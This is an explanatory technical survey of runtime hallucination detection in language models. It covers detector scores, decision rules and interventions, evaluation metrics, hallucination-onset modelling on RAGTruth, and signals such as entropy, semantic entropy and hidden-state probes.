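# Deciding at runtime when a language model has become likely to hallucinate

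## What a runtime hallucination detector is made of

A large language model is a program that continues text. It can answer questions fluently, but some of its output may be false, such as a wrong birth date, a court case that never took place, or an object that is not in the photograph being described. Researchers call such output hallucination. A runtime hallucination detector is a second, usually much smaller program that runs alongside the model and estimates how likely the text is to contain a hallucination. When the estimate gets too high, the detector triggers a response, which may be a warning, a refusal to answer, a search for documents, or a change in how the model picks its next words.

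The older way to check a long answer is to break the finished text into single claims and look each one up. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, point out that one sentence can yield tens of claims, each of which needs several searches and further model calls. That is too slow and expensive to do while a user waits. Most runtime detectors instead use numbers the model already computes.

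### How a model writes

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; "unicorn", for instance, may be two tokens, "unic" and "orn". At each step the model takes in the prompt and everything it has written so far, and gives every token in its vocabulary a raw number called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A decoding procedure then picks a token, either the most probable one or one drawn at random according to the probabilities. The token joins the text and the cycle starts again. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product of single steps:

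p(x₁ … x_m | prompt) = p(x₁ | prompt) × p(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × p(x_m | prompt, x₁ … x_{m−1})

When a language model generates a wrong token, that token becomes part of the input for every later token. The model's probabilities describe which token is likely to come next, not whether the sentence is true. After "born in", for example, a year fits well whether or not the model learned the right one.

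The model turns its input into probabilities through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state or activation, for every position in the text. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) describes this path as a residual stream, in which each layer adds its result to a running vector and the model decodes the last vector to predict the next token. In GPT-2-XL, a small model by present standards, that vector has 1,600 entries.

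A layer uses attention to draw on earlier positions. Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head assigns weights that sum to one across the tokens visible at that step. In a model that describes images, some of those tokens represent parts of the image. *HALMES* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the visible tokens into image, prompt and text already written, and uses the weight on the image tokens as a rough measure of how much the description relies on the image.

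### False about the world, or unsupported by the source

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) separates factuality, which is agreement with the world, from faithfulness, which is agreement with a source that the user supplied. In one of its examples, a news text reports that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but the summary contradicts it by giving the year as 2021. In another, the summary of a text on COVID-19 vaccines adds that China has already started clinical trials. That addition might well be true, but it is unfaithful because the text neither confirms nor denies it.

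When a model is given no source, its claims can only be checked against facts about the world. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Jeddah as the capital of Saudi Arabia. Below, "hallucination" means content that a model states as fact but that is either false or not supported by the document or image it was given.

The two kinds of hallucination need different answer keys, and a detector built for one may do badly on the other. Obeso and colleagues trained theirs to find invented names, dates and citations. They warn that it does not explicitly target contradictions of a supplied text, and that it can miss a false relation between two real people, since neither name is invented. Models also make errors in reasoning. *HALLUGUARD* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) attributes about 98% of a model's errors on a set of mathematics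 problems to faulty reasoning rather than wrong facts. The detector that Obeso and colleagues built still picked out wrong mathematical answers fairly well, although there is no obvious reason to expect this of a detector trained on invented names, dates and citations.

### Score, decision rule, intervention

A runtime hallucination detector has three parts: a score, a decision rule and an intervention. The score is a number computed while the model writes, and it is higher when hallucination seems more likely. The decision rule determines from the scores so far whether to raise an alarm. The simplest rule compares the latest score with a fixed threshold. The intervention is whatever the system does after an alarm. Engineers can change each part separately, so a system that performs poorly may need only a better threshold for its score, or a more useful response to its alarms.

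The detector of Obeso and colleagues shows these parts in a simple form. Its score comes from a probe, a small classifier that takes a weighted sum of the entries in the hidden state at each token and maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The rule raises an alarm as soon as any token scores above a threshold. In their trial on short factual questions, the intervention was to stop writing and output something like "I don't know".

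Suppose a model writes a 120-token biography that is correct except for an invented birth date at tokens 60 to 62. The detector's score stays near 0.1 through token 59, then rises to 0.3 at token 60 and 0.8 at token 61, and the threshold is 0.5. The onset of the hallucination is token 60 and the alarm comes at token 61, a detection delay of one token. Such a delay is realistic because, as Obeso and colleagues observe, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong in a phrase like "born in 2002", and the evidence tends to be concentrated in a few informative tokens. The intervention could then mark the date for the reader, stop the answer, or delete the text back to token 59 and look up the date.

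A check after the answer would make one decision using all 120 tokens, so it would have the most evidence. But by then the model has written more text that builds on the false date, perhaps an age at graduation that depends on it, and if the text appears on screen as it is written, the reader has already seen it. A single decision about the whole answer also doesn't identify which of the 120 tokens is wrong. Answer-level checks can also run earlier. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) includes a setting in which the probe gives its score before the model has written anything. An alarm at that point could make the system fetch documents first, but it applies to the question as a whole and cannot identify a false date that the model hasn't written yet.

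A check on each token makes 120 decisions and can act in the middle of the error, or perhaps just before it. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) notes that the hidden state behind a prediction is available before the model commits to the token, and reports probes that took between 1.3 and 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the generation itself. But a token-level detector has to find the bad token, while an answer-level check only has to judge the whole answer, and *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes on hidden states score lower at this harder task. The detector could also raise a false alarm on any of the biography's 117 sound tokens. If each had a 1% chance of setting off the rule, independently of the rest, the probability of at least one false alarm would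 be 69%.

The remaining design has no detector. It applies a correction at all 120 steps, although something is wrong at only three of them. The correction is meant to change the date and leave everything else the same.

### Counting the errors

A false alarm is an alarm raised when the model is not hallucinating. A miss is a hallucination that the detector doesn't flag. Suppose a batch of biographies contains 1,000 names and dates, and the model invented 100 of them. Suppose also that the detector performs about as well as the best probes of Obeso and colleagues did on long answers, where they caught about 70% of hallucinated items and flagged 10% of correct ones.

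| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 70 | 30 (misses) | 100 |
| Correct | 90 (false alarms) | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of hallucinations that raise an alarm, 70 of 100 in the table. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that raise one, here 90 of 900. Precision is the share of alarms that are justified, here 70 of 160, or 44%. Most alarms are false even though the detector flags only a tenth of the correct items, because correct items are nine times as common as hallucinations. Overall accuracy is a poor guide, since this detector classifies 88% of the items correctly and one that never raised an alarm would classify 90% correctly.

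All these counts depend on the threshold. Lowering it moves items from the second column to the first in both rows. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the score without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random hallucinated item scores higher than a random correct one. For example, if two hallucinated items score 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucinated item scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

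A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many hallucinations. On long factual answers from the open model Llama-3.3-70B, the best probe from Obeso and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.90, against 0.71 for token entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the probe caught 72% of the invented items and token entropy caught 30%. Obeso and colleagues judge their own probes too unreliable for production use.

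Papers also differ in what they count. Obeso and colleagues give each name or date the score of its highest-scoring token and count it once. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) counts each token, so the three-token date in the biography could contribute three hits, or one hit and two misses. The labels can also be wrong. Obeso and colleagues used a larger model with web search to label their data. When they tested this labeller on Wikipedia passages with planted errors, it found 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some "false alarms" in a table like the one above may therefore be real errors that the labeller missed.

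### Two kinds of correction, and a measure for image descriptions

Two interventions recur in this field, and researchers have tested both heavily on models that describe images. Contrastive decoding subtracts the predictions of a worse model from those of a better one. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, contrasted a large model with a small one to get rid of repetition and drift. The versions aimed at hallucination mostly run the same model twice, the second time on a degraded input such as a distorted image. Hu and colleagues give the general form, in which α sets the strength of the correction:

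adjusted logit = (1 + α) × logit with the true input − α × logit with the degraded input

Suppose a model has written "a plate of food with broccoli and a", and gives "fork" a logit of 2.0 and "carrot" 1.8. When the image is blurred, the model relies on common word patterns, and the logits become 2.5 and 0.5. If α is 1, the adjusted values are 1.5 for "fork" and 3.1 for "carrot", so "carrot" overtakes "fork", which had led because of those patterns.

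Activation steering intervenes earlier, on the hidden states. Turner and colleagues ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", subtracted one set of activations from the other, and added a multiple of the difference while the model was continuing "I hate you because". The continuation turned into a declaration of love. The new hidden state is h + αv, where h is the original hidden state, v is the direction and α is the strength. For image descriptions, *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Alvi, Shuvo and colleagues, 2026) obtains a direction by comparing hidden states with the image present and with it masked. Its baseline system has all three parts. The score rises as the current hidden state points further away from that direction. The rule compares the score with a threshold, set at the 80th percentile of scores from when the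 model was answering correctly. If the score exceeds the threshold, the intervention adds the direction to the hidden state at that step only. A rule like this, which switches a correction on or off at each step of generation, is called a gate.

Studies of image models usually report CHAIR, a measure introduced in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018). A program finds the objects that a caption mentions, using a list of 80 everyday categories and their synonyms, and compares them with what human annotators recorded for the image. C_I is the share of mentioned objects that are absent from the image, and C_S is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. For example, a model described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the image had no bench. One of the three objects it mentioned was absent, so C_I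 for that caption is one third, and the caption counts in full towards C_S.

C_S depends strongly on caption length. The captioning models of 2018 wrote single sentences, and between 7.4% and 17.7% of their captions contained an absent object. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) describes the current practice of asking for a detailed description of up to 512 tokens, where a single absent object is enough to count the whole description as hallucinated. Alvi and colleagues measured a C_S of 53% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open image-describing model, but a C_I of only 15.3%. Neither metric counts errors such as a wrong colour or a wrong number of chairs, and a model can improve both by mentioning fewer objects. Hu and colleagues therefore also report coverage, the share of the objects present that the description mentions.

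### Why have a rule at all

The first version of contrastive decoding included a simple rule for when its correction should have no effect. The method subtracts a small model's predictions from a large model's, which also penalises the many easy tokens that the small model gets right. For example, once a text has reached "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99. The subtraction almost completely cancels the two, and a nonsensical continuation can score higher than the right one. Li and colleagues therefore admitted only tokens with at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's top choice. When the large model is nearly certain, only one candidate remains and the subtraction changes nothing.

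Steering has the same weakness, since a vector added at every step also disturbs computation that was going well. Hu and colleagues report that contrastive decoding at every step can spoil correct image descriptions and add absent objects to descriptions that would otherwise have had none. In the biography, a correction could help only three of the 120 tokens and could harm the other 117. A rule that opened the gate only around token 60 would keep most of the benefit with much less risk of harm, provided that the risk of hallucination is concentrated in stretches, or regimes, that a score can identify.

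## What counts as a hallucination-prone regime

A hallucination-prone regime is a condition in which a model is markedly more likely than usual to hallucinate. It can be a property of the prompt. For example, a model asked about a treaty that never existed may invent its terms every time. It can also begin partway through an answer, as when a biography is accurate for 59 tokens and the model then makes up a birth date and a childhood to go with it. Or it can be a period of use. If a company's search tool starts supplying outdated documents, the error rate may rise for every user until someone repairs the tool.

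Risky prompts, changes within an answer, and bad periods across many answers each need a different detector. A system can judge a prompt once, before the model writes anything, but it must check for a change within an answer at every token. A bad period shows up only in the error rate over many answers, since any one of them may look ordinary. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, separates the start of a hallucination within one answer from shifts in the hallucination rate across queries.

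A regime is hallucination-prone if a model is more likely than usual to hallucinate in it, whether or not a particular answer is wrong. Suppose a model gets 2% of birth dates wrong in general, but 30% of those of medieval bishops. Questions about medieval bishops' birth dates are then a hallucination-prone regime, although most of the answers are right. If the model gives a wrong birth date for a famous physicist, the error is outside that regime, and an alarm for questions about bishops won't catch it.

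### Uncertainty and sudden change

A model can be uncertain about its next token without being in a hallucination-prone regime. After "She grew up in", it may spread its probability over "a", "the", "London" and many other tokens, several of which could lead to a true statement. The entropy is high, but the risk of a false statement may be low. Entropy can also be low when the risk is high, as when a model has learned a popular mistake and gives most of its probability to the wrong token.

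A sudden change in the model's predictions might seem a better sign of trouble. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, tested a score that combines sudden change with uncertainty:

score at token t = D + H

H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between those probabilities and those from the previous step. D is 0 when the two sets are identical and about 0.69 when they have no token in common. Chen and colleagues rated each answer by its highest score. On 300 mathematical word problems, wrong answers tended to have higher highest scores, with an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.74 depending on the model and the sampling settings.

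Nearly all of the combined score's predictive power came from uncertainty, measured by entropy. For one small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.657, entropy alone 0.650 and divergence alone 0.511, which is close to chance. Divergence's weak result makes sense because predictions often change abruptly in ordinary text. After "New", the token "York" may be very likely, and one step later it is very unlikely.

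Accuracy also varied with the timing of the peak. In 100 answers from the same model, it was 46% when the peak came in the first quarter of the answer, 35% in the second quarter and 14% in the second half. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model often recovers from an early disruption because enough of the answer remains for it to settle on a sound line of reasoning, whereas too little remains after a late one. To check that this wasn't only an effect of answer length, they repeated the comparison within the first 50 tokens, and accuracy still dropped from 54% for early peaks to 28% for late ones. The samples are small, with only 14 answers peaking in the second half, two of them correct. Accuracy over all 100 answers was 38%, so answers with early peaks were only somewhat more accurate than average.

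On a set of multiple-choice logic questions, the relation was reversed, and the few correct answers had higher peaks. Nearly all the errors on that set were what Chen and colleagues call "stable-but-wrong". They also state that their score is not a hallucination detector. An abrupt change can therefore accompany a hallucination-prone regime, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for one.

### A regime that begins inside an answer

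Researchers need text with the start and end of each hallucination marked to study regimes inside answers. The main source is *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system gives the model documents and asks it to write from them. Six models answered everyday questions from web passages, described businesses from structured data, and summarised news. Two people independently marked the unsupported or contradicted passages in each of the 17,790 answers, and a third reviewed the answers on which they differed considerably. The annotators marked unsupported details even when these might be true.

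Itkin fitted a simple model to these labels, a two-state Markov chain. Each token is either faithful or hallucinated, and the chance that the next token is hallucinated depends only on the state of the current one. To estimate the two chances, Itkin counted adjacent pairs of labels in the training part of the collection:

- After a faithful token, the next is hallucinated with probability 0.0044.
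- After a hallucinated token, the next is hallucinated with probability 0.907.

The chance of leaving the hallucinated state is thus 0.093 per token, and a hallucination lasts 1/0.093, or about 11 tokens on average. An answer of 120 tokens that starts out faithful avoids hallucination only if it escapes 120 times in a row:

chance of at least one onset = 1 − (1 − 0.0044)¹²⁰ = 1 − 0.589 ≈ 41%

In the test part of RAGTruth, 943 of 2,700 answers (35%) contain a hallucination. The chain reproduces the training data it was fitted to quite well but overestimates the risk on the test data, mainly because hallucinations are more common in the training part. Niu and colleagues counted 7,664 affected answers in the whole collection, which leaves 6,721 in the training part. *LUMINA* (2025) gives the size of that part as 15,090 answers, so 45% of them contain a hallucination.

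Itkin also let the probabilities depend on the last two, three or four labels. Each additional label improved the fit by less than 0.35%. These small gains don't justify Itkin's conclusion that the two-state chain describes the dynamics completely, because a test that looks back only four tokens has little power to show whether some answers are riskier than others from the start. Niu and colleagues' figures suggest that they are. The last column below gives the constant chance per token that would produce the observed share of affected answers if every answer had the average length for its task.

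| Task | Mean length | Answers with a hallucination | Implied chance of onset per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 119 | 29.1% | 0.0029 |
| Describing a business | 159 | 68.6% | 0.0073 |
| Summarising CNN/Daily Mail articles | 124 | 30.9% | 0.0030 |
| Summarising recent news | 89 | 27.6% | 0.0036 |
| All | 131 | 43.1% | 0.0043 |

The chance of onset is about 2.5 times as high in business descriptions as in answers to questions, partly because the annotators counted it as a hallucination when a model read an empty data field as "no". Rates also differ between models. GPT-4 hallucinated in 14% of its answers and Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in 66%. All six models date from 2023 or earlier, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems, but a single constant rate would misdescribe any mix of tasks and models that varies this much.

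The risk of hallucination also depends on the position in the answer. Niu and colleagues found that hallucinations occur disproportionately near the end of summaries and answers to questions, while in business descriptions relatively more of them occur in the first half. A threshold that suits the first sentence of a summary may therefore be too lenient for the last.

### How much of the persistence comes from the labels

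The persistence of 0.907 only reflects the average length of a marked passage, so it isn't separate evidence that a model which starts hallucinating tends to continue. If an annotator marks a phrase of 11 tokens, the phrase contributes ten steps that stay in the hallucinated state and one that leaves it, which gives a persistence of 10/11, or about 0.91.

Annotators often mark more than the wrong words. In an example from Niu and colleagues, a web passage gives 24 to 30 weeks as the best time for 3D ultrasound pictures. A model wrote "between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy for the best pictures", and the annotation covers all 11 words, though only the two numbers are wrong. If the annotators had marked just the numbers, the same text would contain two one-word hallucinations and no persistence. The label also places the onset at "between", one word too early.

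Sentence-level labels make the problem worse. GPT-4o labelled whole sentences in the HalluRAG dataset, and *CORTEX* (2026) treats every token of a hallucinated sentence as hallucinated. One wrong digit in a 25-token sentence then produces a persistence of 0.96. *CORTEX* describes RAGTruth as the only public RAG collection with human labels fine enough for token-level work, so there is no obvious second collection for checking Itkin's figure. Even in RAGTruth, the two annotators agreed less about where a hallucination was (78.8%) than about whether an answer contained one (91.8%).

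Some of the persistence must be real, since an invented name takes several tokens and a model may then elaborate on it. Measuring how much is real would require a new annotation that marks only the words that make a claim false. The existing labels show that false claims occupy stretches of text, but not that the model is in an unusual internal state throughout.

The model's own probabilities offer a partial check. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, recomputed the logits for four open models' RAGTruth answers and compared faithful tokens with the tokens at each position in passages marked as hallucinated. Entropy had an AUROC close to 0.8 for the first hallucinated token, but every measure tested was only slightly above 0.5 for later tokens.

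One explanation is that later tokens follow almost automatically from the first, as "orn" follows "unic", whether or not the source supports them. Another is that annotators marked harmless words such as "of pregnancy" along with the error. Snel and Oh take the annotations as accurate, so their results cannot separate the two. In either case, entropy helps detect the start of a hallucination but is of little use for telling whether the model is still hallucinating five tokens later, so waiting for more tokens adds little evidence from entropy. Even with a richer set of 33 signals, Itkin's best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to react to the onsets they caught, about as long as the average hallucination lasts.

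The first-token result also has limits. The AUROC of 0.8 pools tokens from all answers, and Snel and Oh found that it varied widely when computed within single answers. They tested only measures computed from the output probabilities. They suggest that hidden states may carry a stronger signal, but leave testing this to later work.

### A regime set by the prompt

Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, investigated how much the prompt determines whether a model will hallucinate before it starts generating. The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model with 28 layers, and 61 short prompts. Some asked for plain facts ("The capital of Myanmar is a city called"), some contained a false premise ("Since the Amazon River flows through Europe,"), and some mentioned things that don't exist ("The Krasnov Effect in quantum mechanics describes"). The model continued each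 prompt 20 times with random sampling. A program then classified each continuation as correct, hallucinated or neither by searching for keywords.

For 27 of the 61 prompts, the model produced at least two correct and at least two hallucinated continuations. These included 12 of the 14 prompts with a false premise (Akarlar's summary gives 13, but the prompt-by-prompt results show 12), 8 of the 22 about invented things, and 4 of the 14 factual ones. For these prompts, random token sampling determined whether a given answer was true.

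Akarlar compared the model's next-token probabilities in correct and hallucinated runs of the same prompt. The probabilities for the first token are identical because the input is the same. In 23 of the 25 prompts analysed, they diverged sharply after the model had written one token. In the other two, both arithmetic problems, they diverged after two. An early split is unsurprising when a prompt stops exactly where the answer begins. In the Myanmar prompt, the first token largely decides between Naypyidaw, the correct answer, and Yangon. In a biography that goes wrong at token 60, the split would almost certainly come later.

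Akarlar's central experiment used activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run into another and lets the model continue. Copying a state from a hallucinated run into a correct one made the answer false in 87.5% of trials at the most effective layer. The opposite swap corrected a hallucinated answer in at most 33.3% of trials. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5% and 16.0%. Akarlar describes hallucination as a basin that is easy to fall into and hard to leave. In a further test, correction at one token worked in 12.5% of trials, and correction at four consecutive tokens worked in 33.3%. If the same holds for other models, an intervention after hallucination begins must last several tokens, and one badly chosen correction could make a correct answer false.

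The evidence for this asymmetry is weak. Each rate comes from 24 trials, three on each of eight prompts, so one trial changes it by about four percentage points. The 95% interval around 33.3% runs from 18% to 53%, and Akarlar picked the best of 28 layers without adjusting for the number of comparisons. The same correction, at layer 20 after the first token, succeeded in 12.5%, 20.8% and 29.2% of trials in different parts of the study.

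To judge the corrections, Akarlar measured how often the model gave a correct answer when it tried again (10.4%) and after a patch from a correct run on an unrelated prompt (12.5%), but reports no such controls for the opposite direction. If the model rarely answers these prompts correctly on a fresh attempt, almost any disturbance might lead to a false answer, which may explain some of the 87.5%. Akarlar also cautions that larger models, and models trained to follow instructions, may behave differently.

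The last experiment is the most relevant to runtime detection because it uses only information available before the model writes. Akarlar trained a probe on the hidden state at the end of each prompt to predict what share of the 20 continuations would be hallucinated. Its predictions on held-out prompts correlated with the true shares at r = 0.776. It separated prompts with mostly hallucinated continuations from the rest with an AUROC of 0.91.

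Within the categories, however, the correlation mostly disappeared. It was −0.05 among prompts about invented things and −0.20 among those with a false premise. Among factual prompts it was 0.45, which is not statistically significant with 14 prompts. The probe had mostly learned to tell kinds of prompt apart. A system could still use it to look things up whenever a question resembles one about an invented thing, but the probe wouldn't identify which questions of that kind the model is likely to hallucinate on.

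Akarlar also sorted the prompts into five groups by their hidden states, and the average share of hallucinated continuations ranged from 7% to 83%. The 7% is misleadingly low because the word search rarely recognised errors in that group, which appears to consist of the six prompts about numbered US presidents. The search classified 109 of the 120 continuations as neither correct nor hallucinated, and only two as correct.

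### Sudden commitment and gradual warning signs

Akarlar found no gradual drift before the runs split and concludes that the model commits to a hallucination all at once. Some studies of image captioning instead report warning signs, such as attention moving away from the image before an absent object appears. These findings are compatible because two runs with the same text so far have exactly the same hidden states. Any sign of an approaching split would therefore appear equally in the run that goes on to hallucinate and the one that doesn't, so comparing the two can't reveal it.

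On the Myanmar prompt, the model named the wrong city in 17 of 20 continuations, so the risk of error was about 85% before it wrote anything. The first token then determined whether the answer was correct. A detector can estimate the risk from the prompt, or look for an error once that token has been chosen.

Longer answers leave more room for the risk of hallucination to build up. Hallucinations are concentrated near the end of summaries, which is consistent with a slow rise in risk but could also mean that models leave the harder material until last. Snel and Oh mention that tokens before a hallucination may carry a signal, but in their analysis they treat faithful tokens before and after a hallucination alike. Neither they nor Akarlar tested whether risk builds up gradually in long answers.

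### Hard cases

Some answers are hallucinated from the first token. The model in Akarlar's study hallucinated in all 20 continuations of "In the Battle of Thornfield (1623)", which refers to a battle that never happened. A rule that compares each token with the start of the same answer has no faithful text to compare against. Itkin's count of transitions also misses these answers, because they never change from faithful to hallucinated. The prompt sets this regime, so a detector has to recognise it from the prompt or by comparing the answer with others.

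A confident common error is harder to classify. Yangon is a large city and the former capital of Myanmar, so it fits the sentence well. The prompt's error rate clearly makes it a hallucination-prone regime for this model. But measuring that rate requires knowing the right answer, and the probe did not reliably distinguish such prompts from other factual ones. Entropy may not help either, since a model that is wrong nearly every time can be as certain as one that is right.

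A hallucination can also last only a token or two, as when a model writes 1978 instead of 1987 in an otherwise correct paragraph. Annotators may mark the whole phrase, which makes the error look longer than it is. A rule that averages scores over ten tokens would dilute the one high score with nine ordinary ones, so the detector has to use the score at that token, or the system has to treat dates as risky before the model writes one.

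## The signals a detector can read while a model writes

A detector can compute its score from four kinds of signal: the probabilities the model gives its next token, the differences among several answers to the same question, the hidden states, and the attention weights. These signals differ in accuracy, in the access to the model they require, and in whether they are available before the reader sees the text.

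A detector's access to a model is often limited because many companies offer their models only through an application programming interface (API), which accepts prompts and returns text, sometimes with a few probabilities.

| Signal | What it measures | Access needed | Extra cost | Earliest moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token probabilities | How sure the model is of its next token | Probabilities, which some APIs return | Almost none | Entropy before the model picks the token, log-probability just after |
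| Disagreement among answers | How much the meaning varies when the model answers again | Text is enough | Several more answers, and a way to compare them | Once the extra answers are complete |
| Probe on hidden states | Resemblance to labelled hallucinations | The model's activations | Almost none to run, but the labels are expensive | Before the token or one step after it, depending on the probe |
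| Attention weights | Which earlier tokens the model draws on | The model's internals | Reading and storing the weights | Before the model picks the token |

### Next-token probabilities

The log-probability of a token is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. It is 0 for a certain token and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely. Entropy covers all the tokens the model could have picked:

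H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + pₙ ln pₙ)

Suppose a model writes "in 1962" as three tokens, choosing each from only three candidates. The first probability in each row is for the token the model picked.

| Token | Probabilities | Log-probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.90, 0.06, 0.04 | −0.11 | 0.39 |
| 19 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.11 |
| 62 | 0.40, 0.35, 0.25 | −0.92 | 1.08 |

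With three candidates, entropy can't exceed ln 3, or 1.10, so an entropy of 1.08 means the model is close to guessing the last two digits. If random sampling had picked the least likely candidate, the log-probability would have been −1.39, but the entropy would still have been 1.08. Because entropy doesn't depend on which token is sampled, a system can compute it before the model samples one, which makes it convenient for controlling a gate.

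Many detectors reduce the log-probabilities to perplexity, the exponential of their negative average. Perplexity is 2.5 for "62" alone but only 1.42 for all three tokens, because the average then includes two tokens to which the model gave high probability.

These signals work much better on short answers than on long ones. Obeso and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.94 for entropy when Llama-3.1-8B answered trivia questions, but 0.74 on long factual answers and 0.67 on long medical ones. Uncertainty in a short answer usually concerns the answer itself, while a long answer has more places where several continuations would be true.

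*Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (Liang and Wang, 2025) reports much lower figures on similar long answers from Qwen2.5-7B, with 0.51 for entropy and 0.46 for perplexity. But its results table gives identical numbers for AUROC and accuracy, which are different measures, so at least one column is probably wrong. The results of Obeso and colleagues are therefore safer to rely on.

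An average also discards the order in which uncertainty rises and falls. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) treats the log-probabilities as a time series. At each token, its detector takes the log-probabilities of 20 candidates and five derived numbers, such as the entropy and the rank of the chosen token. A small recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward, turns the series into one score for the answer.

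Shapiro and colleagues compared the time-series detector with classifiers they trained on summary statistics. The detector reached a macro-F1 of 0.67, and the best classifier reached 0.43. Macro-F1 combines precision and recall into one score for hallucinated answers and another for faithful answers, then averages the two.

However, the network reads the series in both directions, so it needs the finished answer. A forward-only version reached 0.60, but that score was also computed after the last token. Shapiro and colleagues leave detection during generation to future work. Their detector also has to be retrained for each model. Macro-F1 fell to 0.54 when they applied the detector trained on Llama's log-probabilities to Qwen's.

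### Disagreement among resampled answers

When a model lacks the information to answer a question, it will often give different answers if the question is repeated. Semantic entropy measures this variation after grouping the answers by meaning, so that "Toronto" and "The answer is Toronto" count as the same. It uses the formula for token entropy but replaces the token probabilities with the share of answers in each group.

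*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Canada that gives four answers: "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". Half the answers are Toronto and a quarter are each of the other two cities, so the semantic entropy is 1.04. If all four answers had been Toronto, the entropy would have been 0, even though Toronto is wrong.

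Detectors usually group the answers with an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another. The implementation in *OpenHalDet* (2026) groups two answers together only if each implies the other. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) instead clusters embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and reports that detection works about as well and sometimes better. This makes the comparison simpler, but generating the extra answers still takes the most computation. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one.

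Disagreement among a model's answers doesn't always indicate an error. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) give the example of asking how many jurors sit in a criminal trial, where 6, 7, 12 and 15 are all accepted answers because the number depends on the jurisdiction. Conversely, *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* points out that models trained to follow instructions can give similar answers even when they are uncertain.

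A system can save computation by deciding for each question how many answers to draw. The method in *Efficient Hallucination Detection* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts with a single answer and maintains a probability distribution over how many different meanings the model might express and how probable each one is. From this distribution it estimates the semantic entropy and the variance of that estimate, and it draws more answers while the variance is above a threshold. To find new meanings faster, it takes an earlier answer, replaces an important token with a likely alternative and lets the model continue from there. It gives the new answer a lower weight, since the model might rarely have taken that path by itself.

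On trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B, this method reached an AUROC of 0.86 with an average of two answers per question, compared with 0.76 for standard semantic entropy. With five answers, the scores were closer, at 0.91 and 0.87. The method often needed only one or two answers for questions about a supplied passage, but tended to use nearly the maximum number for hard factual questions.

The way Sun and colleagues labelled the questions probably inflates all these scores. They drew three answers to each question and counted the question as hallucinated if any answer was wrong. A question that the model gets right two times in three therefore counts as hallucinated, and answers to such questions also disagree. A system that has to judge one particular answer has a harder task.

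*Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) had already used the variance of a Bayesian estimate to give harder questions more samples, although Sun and colleagues write that all existing methods use a fixed number. The earlier method matched standard semantic entropy using 53% of the samples. Sun and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so it is unclear how much their version adds.

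### Probes on hidden states

A probe reads the hidden states of the answer the model is already writing, so it doesn't need extra answers. *ShED-HD* (2025) describes a probe by Kossen and colleagues that predicts from one answer whether the semantic entropy would be high. Obeso and colleagues instead trained their probe on labelled hallucinations, which required a large set of long answers with every invented detail marked.

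Obeso and colleagues began with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts that ask for detailed factual answers, and added about ten times as many of their own, covering specialised topics, famous people, citations and court cases. Several open models answered the prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, a commercial language model with web search, picked out the names, dates, places and citations in each answer, searched for evidence, and marked each item as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. They counted both of the last two as hallucinated, so an obscure but true detail could be mislabelled if the search found nothing about it.

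The probe reads the hidden state about 95% of the way up the stack of layers:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state at the token being judged, w and b are learned weights, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. Because the probe uses h, it can score a token only after the model has processed it. The system must therefore delay the display by one step to avoid showing a bad token.

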